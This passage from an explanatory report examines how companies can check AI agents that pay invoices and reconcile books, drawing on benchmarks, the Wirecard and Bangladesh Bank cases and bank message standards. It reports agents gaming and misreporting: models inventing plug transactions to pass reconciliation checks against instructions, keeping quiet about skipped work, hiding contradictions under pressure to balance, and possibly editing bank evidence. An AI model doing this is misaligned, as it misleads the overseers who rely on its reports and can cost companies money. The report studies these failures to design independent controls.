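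Srivastava and colleagues also had the simulated business user press for shortcuts. In the cases the researchers could score, the models complied every time the user asked them to drop validation. A manager trying to clear a backlog before month-end might well ask the same.

These results cover faults in the documents an agent receives, but they don't show whether the agent would notice that another agent had created the receipt from the invoice.

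Microsoft researchers have also published a finance benchmark, but it doesn't require agents to approve or reject invoices. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) includes 28 questions about payables, such as supplier balances and payment history, which agents answer by querying an invented company's ERP system. Answering these questions is useful for a clerk investigating a mismatch. The researchers found Microsoft's own finance agent more reliable than the general-purpose ones.

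### Services, rent and other purchases without a delivery

Services such as consulting can't be physically counted the way goods can. Oracle's *How do Invoice Tolerances Work for Amount and Quantity Variance Holds* explains that the company's software matches goods by quantity and services by amount. For a service, the "receipt" is usually a manager's entry confirming that the supplier has done a certain amount of work.

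In the *TRACE* example, the invoice is for $45,000 and the contract sets a rate of $150 an hour for senior consultants, which works out to 300 hours. The order can confirm the price, but only someone who worked with the consultants, or a timesheet that such a person has checked, can confirm the hours. If an agent fills in the receipt from the supplier's invoice, the match compares the invoiced hours with a copy of the same figure.

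Companies may also pay for services before anyone has confirmed the work, depending on their settings. According to SAP's *Setting Tolerance key DW for Invoice Block*, its cloud ERP system doesn't block an invoice with no goods receipt unless the company switches that check on.

Rent and utility bills often have no purchase order. For rent, the signed lease can replace it because it states the amount, the landlord and the dates. A state check can test whether the invoice agrees with the lease, whether the lease is still running, and whether the company has already paid for that month. For electricity, the company can compare the bill with its own meter reading. These are good substitutes because the figures come from neither the supplier's invoice nor the agent.

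One-off purchases without an order are harder to verify. The catalogue from Dhanyamraju and colleagues includes agents that propose tax codes and ledger accounts for such invoices based on earlier ones. This is a sensible way to save typing, but an invoice's resemblance to earlier ones doesn't show that the company owes the money. If the company paid a false cleaning bill in March, the same bill in April will look normal. The main protection is an approver who knows whether the cleaners came and who sees the invoice itself, not only the agent's summary.

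## Reconciliation when an agent keeps the books

A three-way match helps a company decide what to pay, but it can't show whether the payment happened. Accountants check that by reconciling the ledger with the bank statement. The two balances often differ because some payments haven't cleared yet and the bank may have taken fees that nobody has entered in the ledger. Reconciliation assumes that the bank statement is genuine and that the checker got it directly from the bank.

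### Three reconciliations that balance

Suppose the agent reports on 29 June that it has paid invoice 7781. On 30 June the company pays another supplier $8,200, and the money leaves its bank account on 1 July. The bank has also charged a $60 fee that isn't in the ledger. The table shows the end-of-June reconciliation in three cases, with the same message from the agent in each.

| | Paid and settled | Posted but never sent | Neither posted nor sent |
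|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on the bank statement | $204,400 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Less the other supplier's payment, still on its way | $8,200 | $8,200 | $8,200 |
| Less the payment for invoice 7781, in the ledger but not at the bank | – | $45,600 | – |
| **Adjusted bank balance** | **$196,200** | **$196,200** | **$241,800** |
| Balance in the ledger | $196,260 | $196,260 | $241,860 |
| Less the bank fee | $60 | $60 | $60 |
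| **Adjusted ledger balance** | **$196,200** | **$196,200** | **$241,800** |

The adjusted balances agree in all three cases.

In the second case, the ERP system marked the invoice as paid but the bank never received an instruction. On 30 June the missing $45,600 looks just like the $8,200, and an accountant would call both timing differences. The $8,200 appears on the statement on 1 July, while the $45,600 stays on the list. Electronic payments normally go through within a few days, so by the second week of July someone should ask the bank about the missing payment. If the company reconciles once a month and the reviewer only checks that the totals agree, nobody may ask until August.

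In the third case, which is worse, the agent never requested the payment or the ERP system rejected it, so neither record contains it. A reconciliation can only find differences between two records, so the missing payment won't show up in June's reconciliation or in July's.

A bank reconciliation catches a payment that the agent posted once but sent twice, because the second payment on the bank statement has no matching entry in the ledger.

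### Reconciling the agent's claims

The agent's reports are a third record of the same events, and the company can reconcile them too. For each payment the agent reports, the checker looks for one payment in the ledger and one line on the bank statement. In the third case above, the report about invoice 7781 has neither, so the checker can spot it immediately.

The comparison should start one step earlier, with the list of invoices that someone approved for payment. An agent that quietly skips an invoice makes no claim about it, and in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, agents often kept quiet about files they hadn't opened. Suppose a month's figures look like this:

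| Record | Invoices |
|---|---|
| Approved for payment | 30 |
| Reported as paid by the agent | 29 |
| Paid according to the ledger | 28 |
| Paid according to the bank | 27 |

Each step down the table shows a different problem. The agent skipped one invoice without mentioning it and falsely reported another as paid. A third payment is in the ledger but not at the bank, so it may be on its way or the agent may never have sent it. An ordinary bank reconciliation compares only the last two rows, so it would find only the third problem. The checker needs to compare invoice numbers as well as counts, because a duplicate payment could offset a missing one in the count.

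The software that runs the agent should keep the list of claims, saving each one when the agent makes it. If a manager instead asks the agent at the end of June which invoices it paid, the agent may look them up in the ledger, and its answer will then match the ledger even if it reported something different earlier.

Batch payments are another complication because a bank may show a payment file as a single line, such as $612,000 for 27 suppliers. That line supports the total but not the agent's claims about individual payments, so the checker also needs the bank's report on each payment in the file.

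A state check makes a similar comparison after each job, but only with the ERP system. Reconciling the claims covers the whole month and includes the bank's records.

### Overdue invoices and supplier statements

Accountants already use two other records that can expose a payment missing from both the ledger and the bank. An aged payables report lists a company's unpaid invoices by how long they have been due. If the agent posted invoice 7781 but never paid it, the invoice stays on this report and moves into an older column each month. A manager who remembers the agent's message, or who has the list of claims, can see that the report contradicts the agent's claim.

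A supplier statement is the supplier's own list of the invoices it has sent and the payments it has received. It is good evidence because the supplier wants to be paid and has no reason to repeat the agent's mistake. The table compares both records with the bank reconciliation.

| What happened | Bank reconciliation | Aged payables report | Supplier statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent neither entered the invoice nor paid it | Agrees | No sign | Invoice unpaid |
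| The agent posted the invoice but made no payment | Agrees | Invoice overdue | Invoice unpaid |
| The agent posted the payment but didn't send it | $45,600 on its way for too long | No sign | Invoice unpaid |
| The receiving bank returned the payment | $45,600 receipt missing from the ledger | No sign | Invoice unpaid |
| The money went to someone else's account | Agrees | No sign | Invoice unpaid |
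| The agent posted and paid $48,000 | Agrees | Supplier owes $2,400, if someone posted the credit note | $2,400 credit, if the supplier issued the credit note |

The supplier statement works best, but it is slow and not every supplier sends one. A supplier that was overpaid may be slow to report it. Statements also have timing differences, since a supplier may take a few days to record a payment. Like a bank statement, a supplier statement has to reach the checker without passing through the agent.

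Agents could make the old control of checking supplier statements against the company's books much more useful. The work is tedious, so a company with hundreds of suppliers may do it only for the largest. An agent that has no part in making the payments could request a statement from every supplier each month and compare it with the books.

### How a difference disappears

A reconciliation is working properly when it shows a $45,600 payment outstanding since June. But the agent may have been told to finish the reconciliation, and it can make the item disappear without finding out what happened. It could match the payment to an unrelated $45,600 on the bank statement. It could reverse the payment and enter it again with a July date so that it looks new. Or it could post a plug entry, which adds the money back to the bank account in the ledger and puts the other side of the entry in an account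 nobody checks closely.

An early experiment suggests that agents will do this even when told not to. In July 2025, Penrose, an AI research company in New York, published AccountingBench, in which models tried to close the books of a real software company using a year of its financial data. Penrose compared their work with a certified public accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, struggled to correct the mistakes, and carried them into later months.

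The models still passed the benchmark's reconciliation checks. Penrose's explanation, quoted in a Hacker News discussion mirrored by frontpage, was that they could pass by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones "to make the numbers add up". Penrose had explicitly instructed them not to do this, but wrote that they stopped following those instructions in order to make progress.

AccountingBench tested mid-2025 models on one company's books, and its results are now dated because newer models are far better at accounting. People also create transactions to make books reconcile, and one commenter in the same discussion wrote that bookkeepers do this very commonly. The commenter was anonymous, but the practice is familiar enough that accountants have a name for such transactions, plug entries. The experiment is still a useful example of a check that kept passing while the error in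 the books grew to half a million dollars.

### Replaying an agent's entries

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a single month-end close. The researchers gave six models bundles of invented business documents, such as invoices, bank statements, contracts and payment notices. Each model had to write the journal entries (the debits and credits for the ledger), cite the documents that supported each one, and report the final balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes. The documents were clean text, without the smudged scans and missing pages of real paperwork.

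The documents were consistent in 480 of the 710 bundles. In one of these, a manufacturer owed a supplier £37,480.16, worth $49,601.24 at the exchange rate on the invoice date. By the time the company paid, the rate had changed and the bank took $51,422.78. The correct books show the extra $1,821.54 as an exchange loss, supported by the payment notice. The same entry would be a plug if an agent posted it without such a document, just to clear an unexplained difference of $1,821.54.

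Each of the other 230 bundles contained a deliberate contradiction. In one, a company charged a customer no sales tax because of an exemption certificate, but the certificate had expired and a tax notice gave the California rate as 8.25%. The right response was to identify the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

For the consistent bundles, Tumpati and colleagues scored the balance sheet the model reported. They also scored one that ordinary code calculated by applying the model's own journal entries to the opening balances, a method called ledger replay.

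| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Gap in points | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31.3 | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 40.6 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26.3 | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29.0 | 94% |

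Four of the models had gaps of 26 to 41 points. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet almost half the time, but it reported the right one for only about one bundle in fifteen. It had usually made a mistake when adding up its own entries. In a company, the ERP system does this addition whenever someone posts an entry, so a manager should take the balances from the ERP system, not from the agent's summary.

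Grok-4.3's small gap does not mean its books were complete. It wrote only 40% of the expected number of entries, and Tumpati and colleagues describe its balance sheets as consistent with those entries but incomplete. As with the unpaid invoice, the two records still agree when the same item is missing from both.

Replay also doesn't check whether the cited documents support the entries. In a smaller set of 143 bundles, when Gemini 3 Flash got an entry's accounts and amount right, it still cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. Stronger instructions about citations lowered this rate by only 1.4 points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. If an agent explains a difference in a bank reconciliation by citing a document, someone should therefore open the document. It also seems worth giving the agent only the files related to the item it is working on.

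### Why pressure to balance hides contradictions

If a model's reported balance sheet doesn't follow from its entries, an obvious remedy is to point out the discrepancy. Tumpati and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the smaller set of 120 consistent bundles and 23 contradictory ones. Code replayed the entries and returned the differences, such as reported current assets of $48,500 when the entries gave $51,300, but didn't supply the right answer. The model could then revise once.

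This feedback raised the share of correct reported balance sheets by 30 to 33 points and worked much better than asking for several drafts. Among 45 bundles where Gemini's entries were right but its reported balance sheet was wrong, one round of feedback fixed 84%, while choosing the best of three drafts fixed 29%.

But the models became worse at identifying contradictory documents. The share they identified fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Haiku. There were only 23 contradictory bundles, so these drops are net losses of three, four and twelve bundles, and Gemini's wasn't statistically significant. After a second round of feedback, Gemini's gain in accuracy rose slightly, from 32.5 to 35.8 points, but its loss in detection grew to 21.7 points, which was significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 40.0).

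Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the feedback draws the model's attention to the totals. A model that has missed a contradiction gets a list of differences to fix instead of a reason to reread the documents, so it tries harder to make the totals reconcile. That explains why feedback wouldn't help with contradictions. But detection fell, so the models must also have missed some contradictions they would have identified without feedback. This fits the same idea but is harder to establish. The study looked only at the models' behaviour and didn't establish its internal cause.

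For example, suppose the lines on a supplier's invoice add up to $45,600 but the stated total is $48,000. An agent can post either figure, and debits will equal credits. If it uses one figure in its entries and the other in its report, the feedback will show a difference of $2,400. The quickest fix is to use the same figure in both places, but that removes the agent's best clue that someone should ask the supplier which figure is right.

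Even without feedback, the six models had trouble with this kind of invoice. They correctly identified 98% of the bank statements whose closing balance conflicted with the listed activity, but only 60% of the invoices whose parts didn't add up to the total and 68% of the document pairs that used the same reference for incompatible transactions. Either of the last two problems could lead a company to pay the wrong amount.

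These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and two of the three in the feedback test are small or fast versions. Detection fell most for Haiku, and Tumpati and colleagues describe the trade-off as mild for models that are good at detecting contradictions, so a stronger model may lose very little. But the incentive will remain whenever an agent's instructions reward it for reaching zero.

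### Agents as reconcilers in late 2026

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on month-end work in July. Mercor, which makes tests and training data for AI developers, built the benchmark with Ramp. The 160 tasks are set in ten invented companies, each with accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. In 61 of the tasks, the agent has to reconcile two sources and explain or correct the differences. Accountants wrote an average of about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each task, and an LLM judge graded the answers. The judge agreed with human experts on 97% of the criteria in a validation sample.

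Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on the reconciliation tasks. Each model attempted each task eight times, and the most consistent, GPT-5.6 Sol, got only 2.6% of tasks completely right in all eight attempts. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model got the answer completely right in any attempt.

Experts deliberately made the tasks hard by planting contradictions in the files, and Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly. Agents should therefore do better on routine reconciliations.

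Scores have risen since July. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5% in November, just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. These scores come from a revised set of 100 tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents can't reliably close the books, because the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

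People found this kind of work hard too. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, gave simplified versions of the tasks to twelve licensed CPAs with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They met about 37% of the criteria on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the tasks reward close attention to instructions and hidden details, and the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. Still, it would be hard to defend keeping agents out of well-defined month-end tasks like these on the grounds that people are more accurate.

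A more capable agent can still trust a balance too much, as one of the published APEX-Accounting tasks shows. The task involves a fictional law firm that sometimes pays costs for clients and recovers them later. Recoverable costs belong in account 1300 as an asset. The agent had to reconcile the firm's separate list of these costs with that account and check whether staff had put each cost in the right place.

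Muse Spark 1.1 found that the list and account 1300 both totaled $0.00. It reported that the two agreed and recommended only that the firm relabel $2,950 of costs on the list. But the firm had paid outside lawyers $23,500 on one case and recorded it as an ordinary expense in account 5000 instead of in account 1300. The two records still agreed because the payment was missing from both.

The agent found the lawyers' bills but didn't open the document that authorised the firm to recover those costs, and it took the zero balance as a sign that nothing needed correcting. It met 11 of the 24 criteria. To find the error, it needed to start from the bills and check where each one belonged, just as the checker of invoice 7781 has to start from the approved invoices.

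Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models, and this pattern was common. Depending on the model, 59% to 79% of failures were mainly errors of reasoning, often after the model had found the right documents. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. None of the 74 involved a mistake in using a tool, so tool receipts alone would probably have given little warning. Different models also sometimes made the same mistake. On a task about a new tenant, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the area of one lease as the total for the whole business. If a company has a second model repeat a reconciliation, agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

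### Matches, old items and adjustments

The agent that makes the payments shouldn't choose which bank statement lines prove that it made them. Ordinary code can match most payments by reference number, amount and payee account, using each statement line only once. A separate agent can suggest matches for the rest, for a person to approve.

Matches between one payment and several bank lines need particular care because the amounts can agree by chance. Suppose 30 unmatched lines on the statement add up to $90,000. There are 2³⁰, or more than a billion, ways to choose some of them, but only about nine million possible totals in whole cents, so each total has more than a hundred combinations on average. If the lines vary in size, an agent that searches for a combination adding up to $45,600 will very probably find one, even if those lines are unrelated to the payment. The company should accept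 a combined match only if something other than the amounts connects the lines, such as a shared reference or the bank's breakdown of a batch.

Unmatched items also need an age limit that depends on the type of payment. Three working days might suit an electronic transfer, while a cheque could take a month. When the limit passes, the item should go to someone who can ask the bank. The item's age should be counted from the first time anyone recorded a payment for invoice 7781, so that reversing and reposting the entry doesn't make it look new. The same rule can apply to the agent's claims. If the agent reported a payment on 29 June and there is still no bank line on 3 July, the company can ask why before the month-end reconciliation.

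Adjustments carry the most risk, because one entry can close an item for good. The agent should be able to propose entries but not post them to the ledger. Each proposal should come with a document from outside the reconciliation, such as the bank's notice of its $60 fee. A company may want to let code post small fees automatically, but it should limit the monthly total as well as the size of each one. With a limit of $100 per item and no monthly limit, 500 entries of $90 would write off $45,000 without review. The reviewer should also see a list of every entry that closed an old item, since the final reconciliation no longer shows those items.

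AccountingBench and FinBalance both suggest that an agent's instructions should let it finish with a difference still unexplained. For invoice 7781, a good result on 6 July would be a reconciliation that still shows $45,600 outstanding, with a note that the payment is overdue at the bank and that nobody yet knows why. The instructions could also have the agent check the documents for contradictions, and record what it finds somewhere it can't edit later, before it sees the differences in the totals. FinBalance didn't test that order, but it would stop a later attempt to balance the books from erasing an earlier warning.

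## Evidence from the bank: Wirecard and Bangladesh Bank

Reconciling the ledger with the bank's record works only if that record is genuine and the checker can see it. In two well-known cases, neither involving AI, these conditions did not hold. At Wirecard, a German payments company, the auditor accepted documents about bank accounts that did not exist. At Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, thieves interfered with payment records on the bank's own computers, and staff took days to learn what had happened.

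### Wirecard's trustee accounts

Wirecard reported that partner companies in Asia processed card payments for it, and that a trustee held €1.9 billion connected with this business in escrow accounts on its behalf. At first the supposed trustee was Citadelle, an accounting firm in Singapore, and the supposed bank was Singapore's OCBC. Wirecard said the money moved to two banks in the Philippines in late 2019. On 18 June 2020, Wirecard announced in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that the money made up about a quarter of the group's balance sheet and that its auditor might have received false confirmations. Four days later, Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist.

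Between 2016 and 2018, the auditor, EY, did not ask OCBC about the money and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself, according to *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, a Financial Times story in The Irish Times. Wirecard's supervisory board later hired KPMG, another accounting firm, to investigate press allegations. According to KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), the firm received the trustee's balance confirmations but no bank statements for about €1 billion of supposed payments into the escrow accounts. Nearly all the documents it received were electronic copies that it couldn't authenticate. KPMG traced €85 million through actual bank statements, but these came from Wirecard Bank, a subsidiary of the company under investigation.

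In early 2016 EY asked the trustee, Citadelle, to confirm the balances, which Wirecard's accounts put at about €150 million. Citadelle's director accidentally told the truth, replying in writing that the firm held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that EY then asked Wirecard to "clarify the matter". Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the reply covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle confirmed the €150 million the same day in an email to Wirecard.

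A former Wirecard executive told the Munich court that in later years he made fake bank statements and balance confirmations himself and passed them to Citadelle, which sent them on to EY. If so, EY was receiving documents from the trustee that Wirecard itself had made. In January 2026, a Singapore court sentenced Citadelle's director to ten years in prison for 13 false confirmation letters covering more than €1.1 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). He said he would appeal.

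A direct request to OCBC would very probably have exposed the fraud. Fortune (2020) reported that the bank later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws as the reason it went to the trustee instead. But a customer can normally consent to its bank answering an auditor, and if the trustee had refused, EY would have had good reason to worry.

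In 2020, EY went further and asked Wirecard to move €440 million out of the accounts in four transfers. This was a good test because someone who forges a bank letter can't easily send that much money. Wirecard kept delaying the transfers. Senior managers at the Philippine banks then told EY that the certificates it had seen were "spurious", according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor*. KPMG had also been wary of these certificates. It had seen bank confirmations dated March 2020, but wanted new ones directly from the office at each bank that normally answers such requests. One of the banks said its officers' signatures had been forged on the document bearing its name, according to Inquirer Business' *Wirecard scandal*.

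EY maintains that relying on the trustee complied with the auditing rules at the time. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that Germany's audit regulator, judging the audits as a whole, found that the firm had breached its duties for 2016 to 2018. The regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive and two others continues in Munich, with a verdict due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

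### Bangladesh Bank's empty printer tray

Bangladesh Bank keeps an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sends it instructions through SWIFT, a messaging network for banks. In February 2016 thieves used SWIFT to try to transfer $951 million out of the account. Most of the attempts failed, but $81 million went to the Philippines and $20 million to Sri Lanka. Bangladesh Bank later recovered the $20 million.

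The bank's SWIFT system normally printed payment confirmations overnight. On the morning of Friday 5 February, an official found the printer tray empty and couldn't print the messages manually. "We thought it was a common problem just like any other day," he told police, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Friday is part of the weekend in Bangladesh. On Saturday and Sunday the bank tried to phone New York, where it was also the weekend, but reached nobody. Staff learned of the transfers on Monday, when their SWIFT connection was working again, and then sent orders to stop the payments (FA Magazine, *Printer error triggered race to halt $1b cyber heist*).

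Security researchers believed that the thieves had used malware to manipulate the SWIFT software on the bank's own computers and delay discovery of the theft. SWIFT responded with an update to help customers spot inconsistencies in their local records, according to Fortune (2016). The New York Fed had an accurate record of the payments throughout. But staff in Dhaka normally saw payment confirmations through a system the thieves had broken into, and when the confirmations stopped, they suspected a printer fault.

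### The auditor's rule: ask the bank directly

Bank evidence must both come from the third party and arrive through a channel that the party being checked does not control. If the executive's testimony is right, EY received some documents directly from the trustee, but Wirecard had written them. Bangladesh Bank's confirmations would have been genuine, but thieves could interfere with them before they reached the people who needed them.

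*AS 2310* (2023) sets the rules for confirmations in US audits overseen by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. A confirmation is a written answer from an outside party to an auditor's question. The auditor must choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the answers. The client's internal auditors may help only with other parts of the process. The standard applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

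The standard did not govern EY's work in Germany, and the PCAOB adopted it only after Wirecard had collapsed. Still, several of its provisions fit the case closely:

| Provision of AS 2310 | What happened at Wirecard |
|---|---|
| For cash, get evidence directly from a knowledgeable outside source | EY did not ask OCBC between 2016 and 2018 |
| If a reply goes to anyone but the auditor, ask for it again directly | Citadelle emailed its second answer to Wirecard |
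| Consider whether the party that confirms is objective | Citadelle's director wanted to keep Wirecard's business |
| Check whether someone could have intercepted or altered the reply | EY accepted copies and screenshots |

An auditor can also use a blank form, which asks the bank to fill in the balance instead of agreeing to a figure. The PCAOB notes that this may give more reliable evidence, though fewer recipients answer. Similarly, to verify a single payment, a checker should ask the bank which payments left the account on 30 June and then look for $45,600 among them, because asking "Did you pay $45,600 for invoice 7781?" invites a quick yes.

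Auditors may send confirmations through an electronic intermediary only if the company cannot override the intermediary's controls. A company that gets its bank data through a treasury platform should likewise check whether its AI agent can administer that platform.

### What each bank message means

A bank can send several messages about one payment, and only some of them support the word "paid". ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages, gives them names and codes. The main ones a paying company may receive are:

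| Stage | Message | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Status report (pain.002), code ACTC or ACCP | The bank could read the instruction (ACTC), or has also checked it against the customer's profile (ACCP) |
| In process | Status report, code ACSP | The bank has accepted the payment for execution |
| Settled | Status report, code ACSC | Settlement on the payer's account is complete |
| On the statement | Account statement (camt.053) | The bank has booked the debit |
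| Returned | A new credit on a later statement, with a reason code such as AC04 for a closed account | The money has come back |

The full names of all four status codes begin with "Accepted", including the three that a bank sends before the money has moved, so an agent can easily mistake ACTC for confirmation of a payment. Even ACSC covers only the payer's side. A separate code, ACCC, means that settlement on the payee's account is complete, but many banks don't provide it. Some banks report only rejections, so a company has to find out what a missing status report means at its own bank before it programs a checker to interpret one.

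Returns cause a different problem, because the bank records a return as a new transaction and doesn't delete the original debit. Software that looks for a $45,600 debit on 30 June will still find it after the money has come back, and will miss the return unless it also looks for later credits.

### Cards, ACH, wires and instant payments

How soon a claim that a supplier has been "paid" becomes true depends on the payment method. In the United States, companies commonly pay suppliers by card, wire or instant payment, or through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that processes bank transfers in batches.

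| Method | When the money moves | How it can come back |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Usually a few days after the card issuer approves the purchase | The supplier can refund it, and the payer can often dispute it for around 120 days |
| ACH credit | The same day or within a couple of banking days | The receiving bank normally has two banking days to return it |
| Wire | Usually the same day, and settlement is final | The receiving bank sends a new payment if it can't credit the account, with no single deadline |
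| Instant payment | Within seconds, at any hour, and settlement is final | The payer can ask for the money back, but the recipient usually has to agree |

The two-day ACH limit covers ordinary returns, such as those for a closed account or a wrong account number. The 60-day period that people often quote mainly applies to consumers who dispute a debit that someone else took from their account, so a company paying a supplier doesn't need to wait two months before treating the payment as settled.

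Fast, final payments are easier to verify but harder to undo. If an agent sends an instant payment to a closed account, the payment normally fails within seconds, and the agent can report the failure at once. If it sends a supplier $48,000, which is $2,400 too much, the company may have to ask the supplier to return the excess. With ACH, the company can send a reversal for a wrong amount or a duplicate within five banking days of settlement, though it may recover nothing if the recipient has already spent the money.

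### Invoice 7781 from 29 June to 3 July

Suppose the agent pays invoice 7781 by ACH to an account the supplier has closed. The balances below continue the June reconciliation example, in which the company's bank account held $250,000 before this payment.

| Date | What happens | Bank balance | Is "paid" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 29 June, 14:02 | The ERP system creates the payment and marks the invoice as paid. The agent reports that it has been paid. | $250,000 | No |
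| 29 June, 14:30 | The bank receives the payment file and replies with ACTC | $250,000 | No |
| 29 June, 17:00 | The bank replies with ACSP | $250,000 | No |
| Tuesday 30 June | The payment settles and the bank debits the account | $204,400 | Apparently |
| Wednesday 1 July | The 30 June statement arrives. The other supplier's $8,200 leaves the account. | $196,200 | Apparently |
| Thursday 2 July | The supplier's bank returns the $45,600 because the account is closed | $241,800 | No |
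| Friday 3 July | The 2 July statement arrives, with the return and its reason | $241,800 | No |

The agent's message was premature on Monday, looked correct on Tuesday and Wednesday, and was wrong again by Thursday. A month-end reconciliation dated 30 June would include a genuine bank debit, and whoever prepares it on 1 July cannot know that the money will come back.

The company can handle this by giving each payment a status and a date for the next check. On 29 June the agent could truthfully report, "Payment sent, bank acceptance received, settlement not confirmed." The checker, not the agent, would change the status to "settled" when the statement arrived, and to "settled, return period over" if the 2 July statement showed no return. In this example that statement shows a return, so the checker would reopen the invoice. Managers need a message when a payment they believed was complete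 has come back, but most don't need one at each step.

### Keeping the agent out of the bank feed

Many banks can deliver statements automatically to a company's systems, an arrangement often called a bank feed. To use it as independent evidence against the agent's claims, the company has to deliver the feed somewhere the agent can't write. Common arrangements differ a good deal on this point:

| How the evidence reaches the checker | Does it come from the bank? | Is the channel outside the agent's control? |
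|---|---|---|
| The bank delivers statements to a store the agent can't change | Yes | Yes |
| The checker reads the bank's website with its own login | Yes | Yes |
| The bank delivers statements into ERP records the agent can edit | Yes | No |
| The agent downloads a statement and uploads it for the checker | Yes, if nothing has changed | No |
| The agent summarises the statement | No, the agent wrote the summary | No |

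If the bank data arrives inside the ERP system, the agent may need to read it but doesn't need to edit it.

A downloaded statement can mislead a checker even if the agent is honest. The agent might pick the wrong account, or take the 30 June statement and never look at the one for 2 July. A dishonest agent could change a figure before uploading the file. Screenshots are no more reliable, as EY found.

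A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. When KPMG delivered its report in April 2020, Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) told investors that no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery had been found. KPMG itself concluded that it couldn't say whether the disputed revenues existed, because it hadn't received the evidence. The two statements are compatible, but an investor would draw very different conclusions from them. An agent could likewise write "no failed payments found" after a search in which it never opened the bank statement.

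A protected feed can also stop arriving, which the company should treat as a warning until someone explains it. If statements normally arrive by eight each morning, the checker can raise an alarm at nine, and a person can call the bank on a number the company already has. The agent's bank login should not be able to switch off statements or change where the bank sends them.

Balances can reveal a missing day, because each statement should open at the previous one's closing balance. If the 2 July statement never arrives, the checker will see a closing balance of $196,200 on 1 July and an opening balance of $241,800 on 3 July. The $45,600 gap points to the missing return. This test won't catch an agent that can rewrite every statement, but it works well for detecting lost files and selective uploads.

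A small company doesn't need special software for this. A manager with a view-only login can open the bank's website and look for the payment. AS 2310 lists much the same step among the alternatives for auditors who can't get a reliable confirmation. The auditor views the account directly on the bank's secure website. The manager should type the address or use a saved one, and not follow a link from the agent.

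### Whose account is it?

A bank statement doesn't show whether the account belongs to the pump supplier, but some countries now have a service for checking this. In the UK it is called Confirmation of Payee. In the euro area it is called verification of payee, and banks have had to offer it since October 2025. Before the payment goes out, the payer's bank sends the payee's name and account number to the payee's bank, which replies that they match, nearly match or don't match.

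This is good evidence because it comes from the bank that holds the account. The company should have its software save the reply where the agent can't edit it, and block the payment if the names don't match. Otherwise the agent may click past a warning. The check also doesn't cover every payment. Euro-area businesses can opt out of it when they send payments in bulk, which is how many of them pay suppliers. The United States has no universal equivalent, and under its commercial law a receiving bank can generally rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name and number identify different parties.

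A name check can also fail when two companies share a name. It might well have reported a match for Evaldas Rimasauskas, who had given his company the name of the supplier he impersonated. Calling the supplier is a better test, but the caller shouldn't take the number from the agent, which may have copied it from the same fraudulent email as the bank details.

### Details that the bank only repeats

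Some of the text on a bank statement comes from the payer. The company's own software usually puts the reference, such as "invoice 7781", in the payment file, and it may supply the payee's name too. If the agent pays the wrong supplier and enters 7781 as the reference, the statement may well show a payment for invoice 7781, because the bank repeats what the agent entered without checking it.

The amount, the booking date and the receiving account are stronger evidence than the name and reference. A checker should therefore compare the payee's account number, where the bank supplies it, with the protected copy of the supplier's bank details, and use the name and reference only to find the right line.

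The bank also has no record of the 380 pumps in the warehouse, so it will send and confirm $48,000 as readily as $45,600. It would pay a duplicate invoice, or a supplier that delivered nothing. The bank checks that the instruction came from a login with permission to pay, but if the agent holds that login, the bank can't tell whether anyone at the company agreed to the payment.

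## Separating duties: Barings, Citibank and agents that approve each other's work

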